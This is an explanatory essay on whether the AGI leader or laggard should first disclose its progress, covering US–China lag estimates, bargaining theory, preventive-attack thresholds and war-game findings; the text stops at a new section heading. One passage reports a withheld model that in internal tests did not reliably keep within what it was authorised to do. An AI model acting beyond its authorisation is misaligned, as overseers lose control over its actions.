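# Which state should disclose first how close it is to AGI, the leader or the laggard?

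## What would a state reveal that its rival does not already know?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive and how to recognise it, but governments already treat it as a possible source of military and economic power. The United States and China, whose companies build the most capable models, openly compete for it, although they began a dialogue on AI in 2026. Neither government can be sure how close the other country's laboratories are to AGI. The leader and the laggard have different things to lose, so it is not obvious whether either should tell the other where it stands, or which should go first.

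The AGI threshold is the point at which states expect AI to sharply shift the balance of power between them. A state's distance is the time or capability that still separates its most advanced AI from that threshold. The gap is the difference between the two states' distances. The state nearer the threshold is the leader, and the other is the laggard. According to estimates published in 2026, including one in Chinese state media, the United States is the leader.

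Suppose the leader is twelve months from AGI and the laggard eighteen. If the leader announces its twelve months, the laggard learns that it has a year to stop a rival it may be unable to resist afterwards. A preventive attack (force or sabotage meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even though the rival is not about to attack) may then look attractive. If the laggard announces its eighteen months, it gives nobody a reason to attack, but the leader learns that it is six months ahead and can refuse concessions it might otherwise have made. Each state would therefore prefer the other to disclose first.

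The first state to disclose how far it is from AGI also reveals the gap between the two states. If the leader says it is twelve months away, a laggard that knows it is eighteen months away can work out that it is six months behind, while the leader learns nothing in return.

The gap between the two states is also a poor guide to danger. It is six months if the leader is twelve months from AGI and the laggard eighteen, and also if they are sixty and sixty-six months away. The laggard has cause for alarm this year only in the first case, but an observer who can measure only the gap cannot tell which case applies.

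### What there is to disclose

A state's estimate of how close it is to AGI is the most sensitive thing it could announce and the hardest to prove, because it is a forecast. The estimate combines what the best system can do today with a guess about the speed of progress and a judgement about what counts as AGI, so two honest officials with the same information could reach estimates that differ by years.

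Even if a state publishes only an estimate of the gap, a rival that knows its own distance from AGI can use it to work out the other side's. The rival also learns how well foreign analysts understand its programme. The US government publishes such estimates as a matter of policy. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, must evaluate China's frontier models (the most capable of their day) and publish the results. CAISI lists the state of international AI competition among the things it must assess.

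A state could also disclose the chips, staff and methods behind both numbers. Inspectors can count chips. A headcount is easy to give, and a rival would learn rather little from it. But if the leader explains a training technique, the laggard can use it. The best evidence that a state is close to AGI may therefore help its rival get closer too.

### Companies know before governments do

Companies build the leading models in both countries and hold most of the information about them, so a government may not know how close it is to AGI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which teams act as governments and AI developers racing towards transformative AI. The facilitators concluded that states will keep catching up with the effects of the previous generation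 of technology unless they regulate the pace of progress or invest in anticipating it. They also saw firms in the game stress safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. These recollections of a game illustrate how a government can fall behind its own industry, but they don't measure how far behind any real government is.

Washington does know something about what its AI laboratories have built. For a July 2026 report, CAISI ran versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards switched off, which the public cannot do. But CAISI can test a finished model without knowing what the company is training next. What one agency learns also may not reach others. In Just Security, a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls that CAISI tested R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, within a week of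 its release. The results then stayed inside the government for months while Commerce Department leaders failed to decide what to do with them.

Companies also have their own reasons for silence. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, argue that states conceal how they use AI in diplomacy and security, while their suppliers face commercial and contractual pressure not to reveal failures, so the most consequential uses are the least visible. The paper covers the use of AI systems rather than progress towards AGI, but the incentives plausibly carry over, because a laboratory that reports a weakness helps its competitors and worries its customers.

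When companies do disclose what their models can do, their aim is to attract customers and investors. The Beijing company Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion. By mid-July it was worth about $65 billion and was planning a second listing in Shanghai to raise more money. In June it released GLM-5.2, which it claimed was between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in capability. A company in that position gains from looking close to the frontier, regardless of what Beijing might want Washington to believe.

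A rival can even learn from a product launch what a state might otherwise disclose. On July 16, 2026 Moonshot, another Chinese company, released a model named Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), US policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, and it beat Opus 4.8 in the same evaluator's broader text ranking at 40 per cent lower cost. British and American testing bodies soon assessed its hacking ability, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below that of the most recent frontier models. Americans therefore had reason to revise their view of the gap twice in a single month, without any announcement from Beijing.

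### What the rival can see

The most fully explained general estimate is a May 2026 one by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which users can reach only through a service the developer controls. This is a rough proxy for comparing China with the United States, because the strongest open-weight models of 2026 came largely from China and the strongest closed ones from the United States, but it can miss closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

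Edwards and Emberson use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, they took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world had not been significantly better than it. The lag is the time since that date, and it averaged four months. The criterion is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the resampled sets of scores. When they required its central estimate to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 ECI points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two models OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

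Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively to the public ones. Closed laboratories also do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that the first effect makes public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap, since testers may reach Chinese models through outside hosting services that degrade their performance.

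*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only cybersecurity. Testers gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking problems, which ranged from the level of a technically minded novice to that of an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. The testers also had the models attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier, and V4-Pro did worse than an older model that had never led the field.

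AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It warned that the result cannot be extended to other skills, and that it does not predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the Chinese models, so it probably slightly underestimated their ability.

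A broader comparison, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), places models on a scale of ability estimated from their results on many tests, much as chess ratings are estimated from results against many opponents. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger solves it about 91 per cent of the time. On this scale GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. On hacking alone it was similar to Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months.

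Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between two models that are both newer than Opus 4.6, but it scored significantly below Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI keeps private so that no developer can train on it. CAISI found the same pattern with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which looked roughly level with American models on benchmarks DeepSeek had selected but trailed them on the suite CAISI had committed to in advance.

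CAISI found that V4 Pro lagged by about eight months overall and that the gap was widening, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The article adds that CAISI probably has its own political agenda, and that an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap. The newsletter Interconnects AI attributes part of the disagreement to the choice of tests, because a few benchmarks on which Chinese models do badly can change CAISI's total a great deal. It also criticises both CAISI and Epoch for running models in a simple standard set-up instead of the coding tools for which developers train them.

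Later estimates still differ. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking as of October. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026) described Chinese models as "potentially only 3-6 months behind". In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the gap at up to nine months. It cited export controls, China's still-maturing chip industry and a crackdown on distillation, which is training one model on another's answers.

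| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, general index | 4 months (6 on a stricter criterion) |
| The Decoder, reporting CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five fields | about 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models, all fields | about 6 months |
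| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Chinese models and their competitors | up to 9 months |

The rows support a lag in released models of between four and nine months. They do not establish a trend, because they cover different skills and different models, and the estimates vary as much between methods as they do over the year.

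*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in the state-run China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Such a percentage depends heavily on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and Mythos Preview 99.5 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, but on the private software test they scored 41.7 and 80.1 per cent.

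Inputs are partly visible too. A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs land, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, first among those in operation in September, at about 946 megawatts. Spending is also partly visible. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the biggest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. Power and money limit what a laboratory can train, but they do not show what it has trained or how efficiently.

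Washington knows about some of China's inputs because it licenses them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that Chinese orders for it were few. He also said China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A country can be years behind in chips but only months behind in models, so neither lag can be inferred from the other. Bessent was defending export controls at the time, so he had reason to stress Chinese weakness.

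Outsiders can examine the laggard's models more closely than the leader's, at least once the models are released. When Z.ai publishes a model's weights, CAISI can download them and run the model on its own servers, as it did with GLM-5.2. An open release is therefore a verifiable disclosure, meaning a statement backed by evidence that the other side can check. Outsiders can check much less about closed American models. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and it rates that estimate as likely. It puts GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵ but calls the figure speculative, and it gives no estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

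### What stays out of sight

Every estimate of the lag above rests on models that somebody outside the developer could test, but laboratories also withhold some models. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Outsiders learned that the model existed and why OpenAI was withholding it, but they could not measure it themselves.

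A second case shows that a company can reveal part of what an unreleased model can do. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by such a model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so a foreign mathematician can verify them without access to the model. The manuscripts are good evidence of the model's strength in mathematics but weak evidence about how far it has come in other cognitive work.

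Withheld models distort the measured gap in a way that simple arithmetic can describe. Let *G* be the lag between release dates, *h*₁ the time for which the leader keeps a finished model to itself, and *h*₂ the same for the laggard. The true gap is then

*G* + *h*₁ − *h*₂.

Testers can estimate the lag between released models (*G*), but each side has only a poor idea of how long the other holds its models before release (*h*). If American laboratories hold models for three months and Chinese ones publish at once, a measured lag of four months is really seven. If the Chinese laboratories hold theirs for three months and the American ones publish at once, it is really one. Chinese companies have often published their models' weights, but a company that usually does so can still keep its best model private.

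The share of a laboratory's own research done by AI is even more important, and harder for a rival to see. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, progress can speed up without new data centres that would show up in satellite images, and the distance to AGI can shrink faster than past releases would suggest. In September 2026, two companies made claims about this share. Anthropic stated in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI (2026) announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities.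 OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

These disclosures are the closest anyone has come to stating how far away AGI is. OpenAI's target has a date, eighteen months after the announcement, but it is a company's goal for a research tool, and the AGI threshold may lie well before or well after it. The evidence is also thin. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much its models had contributed, and OpenAI relied on its own measurements. No outside body has checked either claim, and both companies have products to sell. A reader in Beijing cannot tell from the number whether 26 per cent of research means that research goes 26 per cent faster or much less than that, and quite possibly nobody at Anthropic can either.

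A state considering disclosure also has to guess what its rival has already stolen. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw in the Intelligence Rising games. If a rival copied a method a year ago, a government that discloses it tells that rival nothing new, and may never learn that the method had been stolen.

A disclosure has an effect only if it changes what the rival believes. The size of that change depends on how much more likely a state near AGI is to make the disclosure than a state far from it. Suppose a laggard thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the leader is within a year of AGI. If the leader boasts about its progress, and a leader that close is only 1.1 times as likely to boast as a more distant one, the prior odds of 3 to 7 are multiplied by 1.1 and the laggard's estimate rises only to 32 per cent.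 Test results that are four times as likely to come from a leader that close would raise the estimate to 63 per cent.

A Chinese admission that its released models lag American ones by six months would barely change Washington's estimate of China's progress, because CAISI has already published much the same figure. A new score for a released American model would also add little to what Beijing knows. Inspection results for an unreleased American model, or an audited record of how much research AI now does inside American laboratories, could change Beijing's estimate a great deal. Washington would have to revise its own estimate just as sharply if a Chinese laboratory proved that it had been withholding a better model than the ones it sold.

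## Why might revealing a lead invite an attack?

A laggard that learns how close its rival is to AGI can work faster, steal what it lacks, bargain or wait instead of attacking. A war would do great harm to both states, so anyone who thinks disclosure invites attack has to explain why the two would not reach a settlement.

The standard explanation comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon argued that because fighting wastes lives and money, there is nearly always some way to divide what is in dispute that both states would prefer to a war. Rational governments may still fail to agree on one for two main reasons. First, each knows its own strength better than the other does and has a motive to exaggerate it, so they may disagree about who would win. Second, a state may be unable to bind itself today not to exploit the power it will hold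 later, which is known as a commitment problem. Fearon gave less weight to a third reason, that some prizes can't be divided.

A commitment problem can cause a war even between states that agree on every fact. Suppose the leader and the laggard dispute something worth 10 points a year for ten years. If they fight today, each has an even chance of winning all 100 points and each loses 10 to the war, so fighting is worth 40 to either side. Any settlement that gives the laggard between 40 and 60 points is better than war for both. But suppose the leader will pass the AGI threshold in a year, and the laggard's chance of winning a war will then fall to 5 per cent. With 90 points left to win, the laggard would gain 4.5 on average by fighting and lose 10 to the war. It would not fight, so the leader would not have to give it anything. Even if the leader hands over all 10 of the first year's points,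 the laggard gets 10 by waiting and 40 by fighting now.

The leader would promise the laggard 45 points over the decade, since that leaves it with 55 instead of the 40 it expects from war. But nothing would make it keep handing over points after the first year. The laggard knows this, so it attacks, even though both states would have been better off with the deal.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains why the size and speed of the shift in power matter. If the laggard's chance of winning fell only to 45 per cent after a year, fighting then would still be worth 30.5 points to it, so the leader would have to leave it at least that much. With the first year's 10 points, waiting would be worth 40.5, slightly more than fighting now. A bargain is therefore possible if the laggard's chances decline slowly, but not if they decline fast.

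If the leader announces that it is a year from AGI, the laggard learns that a shift in power is close, though the announcement does not cause the shift. A laggard that expected to decline gradually over decades might have settled with the leader. After the announcement, it may instead attack within the year, before its threats lose their force.

### A rule for when to attack

A simple decision rule, meant only as an illustration, shows how much a disclosure has to change before a state attacks. Let *q* be the state's belief, as a probability, that its rival is near AGI. Let *s* be the chance that an attack works, *L* the loss that a successful attack would prevent, and *c* the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. The state attacks when

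*q* × *s* × *L* > *c*.

The attack threshold is the probability that its rival is near AGI above which a state prefers to attack. Under this rule it is

q* = c / (sL).

The table sets *L* at 100 and works out the threshold for three kinds of attack.

| Attack | Chance of success | Cost | Attack threshold (q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on data centres | 0.5 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Covert sabotage | 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 |
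| Strike that risks nuclear war | 0.5 | 200 | 4 |

A probability cannot exceed 1, so a state with a threshold of 4 never attacks, however sure it is that its rival is near AGI. Covert sabotage is the least likely of the three to work, but it has the lowest threshold because the state loses so little if it fails. These numbers are invented, but even if the losses from sabotage tripled, its threshold would remain below that of the strike.

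The laggard from the previous section, which puts the chance that the leader is near AGI at 30 per cent, already has reason to sabotage the leader's programme but not to bomb it. The boast raises its estimate only to 32 per cent, so it still has no reason to strike. The test results raise the estimate to 63 per cent, well past the threshold for a strike. Those results were four times as likely to come from a leader near AGI as from one far from it, but anything more than about 1.6 times would have been enough. Evidence as strong as the test results, but pointing to a leader far from AGI, would lower the estimate from 30 per cent to just under 10 per cent, barely low enough to make sabotage unattractive.

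The conclusion about nuclear war is less secure than the table suggests, because it depends on *L*. If the laggard is certain, a strike with a cost of 200 and an even chance of success becomes worthwhile once *L* exceeds 400. If the laggard values the loss of its independence at *L* = 1,000, the threshold falls from 4 to 0.4, the same as for the ordinary strike. A leader's claims about how powerful AGI will be can therefore be as provocative as its claims about when it will arrive.

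The rule also assumes that the laggard cannot attack later. If the laggard expects to have an equally good opportunity and better information next year, it has a reason to wait even when its estimate is above the threshold. It has less reason to wait if the leader discloses when it expects to reach AGI.

### Would an attack work?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the most confident prediction of sabotage. They write about superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks and might follow AGI. They argue that if one state seeks dominance through superintelligence, its rivals will disable the project, because their survival would be in danger whether that state controlled the system or lost control of it. They call this stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction,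 and believe the AI powers are already in it.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an attacker that starts with espionage and then turns to covert sabotage. Insiders might tamper with training data or a model's weights, and hackers might degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that fails, the attacker can openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and then bomb the data centres, although Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing is probably unnecessary. They see little prospect of defence, because data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

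This argument is more convincing for covert attacks than for open ones. Training runs have unpredictable results even without interference, so a laboratory with a disappointing model may never find out that someone sabotaged the run. The attacker therefore risks little, as in the second row of the table.

In February 2026, the American research organisation RAND published a reply, Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Mazarr argues that the threat behind MAIM is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Mazarr adds that the threat would not restrain a state that expected to reach superintelligence before it was attacked. Mazarr's objection is strong against bombing but weaker against sabotage, which might need to disrupt only one training run.

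An attack's chance of success also depends on what the leader builds. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack, drawing on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. In the rule above, if dispersed and hardened data centres cut the strike's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.2, the threshold for attacking rises from 0.4 to 1. Even a laggard certain that the leader is near AGI would then gain nothing by attacking, so the leader could disclose far more safely.

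Hendrycks and colleagues regard such fortification as dangerous in itself, because rumours of it could make rivals fear a bid for dominance. They favour formal understandings that neither side will attempt it, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. Hardening may thus lower *s* while raising *q*. If the leader builds the fortifications years before AGI looks close, they can be in place before rivals' alarm matters. Building them in the same month as announcing a breakthrough would be about the worst timing.

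### Would leaders think they had to attack?

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, built a framework of variables for when a state might attack and applied it to three scenarios. In his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) lists the four variables from a later version as the nature of the expected shift in power, how effective preventive measures would be, what the state would lose by taking them, and whether its leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

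These variables roughly match the terms of the rule. Effectiveness is *s*, cost is *c*, and the nature of the shift affects both *q* and *L*. A belief that conflict is inevitable raises *L*, because a state that expects a stronger rival to attack or bully it has more to lose by waiting. According to the passage Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", that the change will be rapid, and that the first state's advantage will last. If AI spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces, the danger would be lower, because a laggard could still hope to catch up.

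Even so, Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that preventive war is more likely to be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings but broadens the comparison from preventive war to preventive attacks, which include actions short of war.

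The finding about monopolies undermines part of the usual fear that revealing a lead invites attack. If a state that already has AGI is the more likely attacker, its target is a laggard about to catch up, as when the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The dangerous disclosure would then be the laggard's announcement that it has nearly reached AGI too. The decision rule suggests one possible reason why the leader would be more likely to attack, which is that it knows from experience what a rival would gain from AGI and may have better means of attack and better defences against retaliation. A laggard considering an attack on the leader has to guess at that gain and may have to use inferior weapons.

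Clark also concludes that the future of conflict over AI depends largely on whether national leaders believe in AGI's power. Governments that treat it as an ordinary technology have little reason to bomb another country over it. He notes that this is awkward for people who want to brief policymakers about powerful AI, since learning more about it may make leaders more alarmed.

Public arguments for winning the race carry the same risk. Katzke and Futerman (2024) observe in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that the technology would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. But a rational rival that shares those assumptions has good reason to stop the United States. If a leader tells its legislature that AGI will settle the contest with its rival, it cannot expect the rival to dismiss the claim as rhetoric.

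*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that states would launch a preventive war over AI. Policymakers who have never seen superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. It is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. Both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues also point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and suggest that a state might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this especially likely if it were evident that the rival's leading AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

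A rival may hold back from attacking partly because its policymakers have nothing concrete to fear. A disclosure could change that by giving them inspection results or an audited record of AI doing a laboratory's research. A leader that proved its systems were speeding up their own development would remove some of the disbelief among rivals that protects it.

Fearon himself doubts that AI would overturn the nuclear balance. Rendall and colleagues report that he argues in a 2025 essay that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, a nuclear-armed laggard has much less to lose than in the alarming scenarios, and *L* may never approach the level at which a strike would make sense. But the laggard's leaders would have to believe this, and their own advisers might tell them otherwise.

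An attacker would need some idea of when to act. Mazarr argues that there is no obvious threshold for launching an attack, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would bring absolute dominance. According to most of the reports he has seen, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual and think the spread of AI through the economy matters as much as the strength of the best model.

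This is a good argument against expecting an attack by default, but it gives a leader a reason to stay silent. If the laggard hesitates partly because it cannot identify the critical moment, a leader that announces it is twelve months from AGI removes that reason to hesitate. Gradual progress would make the date less meaningful, though a frightened government might act on it anyway.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary that an Argentine military engineering faculty republished, notes that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong. It might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while the size and nearness of the danger are unclear. Disclosure can therefore calm the laggard or make it less cautious, depending on what it feared beforehand.

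Beijing may form its estimate without Washington's help. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects China to follow American AI closely and doubts that American security is good enough to stop it from tracking technical work inside US projects. But the paper also says that scepticism that language models will scale to superintelligence seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States. The two governments could therefore read the same American test results and reach very different estimates of *q*, because a Chinese official who thinks language models are a dead end would not be much alarmed by an excellent one.

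A company's announcement could also alarm a rival state. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American state power, according to research cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). Beijing may interpret an American company's boast to investors as a statement about the United States.

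### What happened in war games

Nobody has yet fought over AGI, so researchers have had people role-play the situation. In Intelligence Rising, the exercise from the previous section, governments that saw themselves as falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). A leader has reason to fear that disclosing its progress would provoke the same response. However, this result does not show how often governments used military action or how much the leader's own announcements contributed to it.

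RAND designed the game Breakwater to study preventive action. Players explore when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect their willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more or less stable. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) presents the results as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. These are useful for deciding what to study next, but there were too few sessions to estimate the probability of war.

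In another set of RAND exercises, participants advised the US government on how to respond to an AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI gave an advantage to the first state to reach it recommended a more aggressive response, one that would require the government to bypass its traditional procedures. This is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's emphasis on first-mover advantages. Recommendations also depended on how much time participants thought they had, and that depended on how they defined AGI. This suggests that two officials can respond very differently to the same announcement because they mean different things by "AGI".

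Communication can fail even when one side is trying to calm the other. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls helping to organise a closed-door simulation of a crisis between the United States and China. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A leader that discloses its progress to reassure the laggard runs the same risk. The laggard may conclude that it is too late to catch up, even if the leader only meant to show that it had nothing to hide.

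These exercises cannot show how often any of this would happen in reality. Players don't suffer the real consequences of a bad choice, and they may attack partly to find out what happens next. The designers decide how powerful AGI is and how well sabotage works, so they set the values of *L* and *s* before play begins. Girven describes the goal of RAND's two-hour "Day After AGI" exercises as "not prediction but preparedness".

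The results of mathematical models of the race depend heavily on the modeller's assumptions. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) to a model of the race, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. A model without those dangers would leave out one of the main reasons for two rivals to hold back.

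### What disclosure can fix, and what it cannot

A laggard may overestimate how close the leader is to AGI just as easily as underestimate it, but people who fear that disclosure invites attack assume that it underestimates. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong, so two states may disagree about the balance of power and each may expect to win a war. This is Fearon's problem of private information, and credible disclosure is the natural remedy.

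Suppose a laggard puts the chance that the leader is near AGI at 60 per cent, when the leader is in fact many years away. That is high enough for the laggard to strike under the rule above. If the leader disclosed evidence four times as likely to come from a state far from AGI as from one near it, the laggard's estimate would fall to 27 per cent, below the threshold, so the leader would be safer disclosing than staying silent.

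Hendrycks and colleagues support transparency on similar grounds. They want states to distinguish projects that threaten the balance of power from data centres that run consumer services, so that nobody sabotages the latter by mistake. They suggest that the threat of attack gives states leverage to demand inspections, and that AI systems might one day inspect a facility and report only whether it is developing a dangerous model. But transparency protects a leader only if its rival finds its projects acceptable. If inspectors confirm that the leader is a year from a decisive advantage, the laggard learns what to attack and how long it has to do so.

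It is also easier to prove that AGI is near than that it is far away. A laboratory can show that it is near by letting outsiders test a powerful model. To show that it is far away, the leader would have to prove that no better model exists anywhere in the country, and companies sometimes withhold their best models, as the previous section explained. A leader still far from AGI has the most to gain from an honest disclosure, but its disclosure is the hardest to verify.

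More information cannot solve a commitment problem. In the example at the start of this section, the laggard attacked because it knew how strong the leader was and what would happen in a year. Patell and Guest also distinguish commitment problems from information problems. States have an information problem if they would stop fearing one another once they knew everything about each other's abilities and motives. If a state would gain by breaking its promise later, the problem is one of commitment, and solving it requires changing what that state can do or what it would gain by breaking the promise.

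They therefore ask whether the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Even a modest increase in trust may be enough to keep a rival from attacking. The rival may doubt that AI can give one state a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy a rival, and each doubt makes an attack less attractive.

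The rule can include this by adding a term *r*, the laggard's estimate of the chance that a leader with AGI would use it to ruin the laggard. The average loss that a successful attack prevents is then *r* × *L*. In the table's three cases, *r* was 1. If the laggard puts *r* at 0.5, the threshold for a conventional strike doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, so strong evidence that the leader is near AGI, which raised *q* to 0.63, would no longer provoke one. Covert sabotage is much harder to prevent, because at the same *q* the laggard would still find it worthwhile unless *r* fell below about 0.16.

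This sort of trust is harder to create when the expected shift in power is larger. Patell and Guest give the example of a public promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, which works by penalizing the leader if it breaks its word. Suppose the leader would lose 30 points in reputation and cooperation by breaking the promise. It would keep the promise if it could gain only 10 points by exploiting its lead, but an aggressive leader would break it if AGI raised the gain to 500. Such a leader would still make the promise, because it loses nothing until it breaks it. Since a restrained leader would make the same promise, the laggard would have no reason to change its estimate of *r*.

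Penalties that seem large now may also become trivial. A fine that would hurt the US government today might matter little if AI had multiplied the size of the economy. Damage to a country's reputation matters mostly because other states can refuse to deal with it in future, and such refusals do much less harm to a state that no longer needs them. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to benefit.

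Even a sincere promise may not hold, because the people who made it may be out of office when AGI arrives, and those who remain may change their minds once dominance is within reach. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. In game theory, a player's "type" means the characteristics that others cannot observe. Rivals cannot learn from a disclosure about laboratories who will control those laboratories in three years.

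Patell and Guest therefore also consider foreclosure guarantees, which are actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy a rival even if it wanted to. But in the hardest case, where everyone is certain that the United States alone will acquire the new capabilities, they think credible restraint may require technical breakthroughs as well as a large policy effort. A leader that announces and proves that it is twelve months from AGI brings the situation closer to that case.

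## Why might revealing a lag weaken a state?

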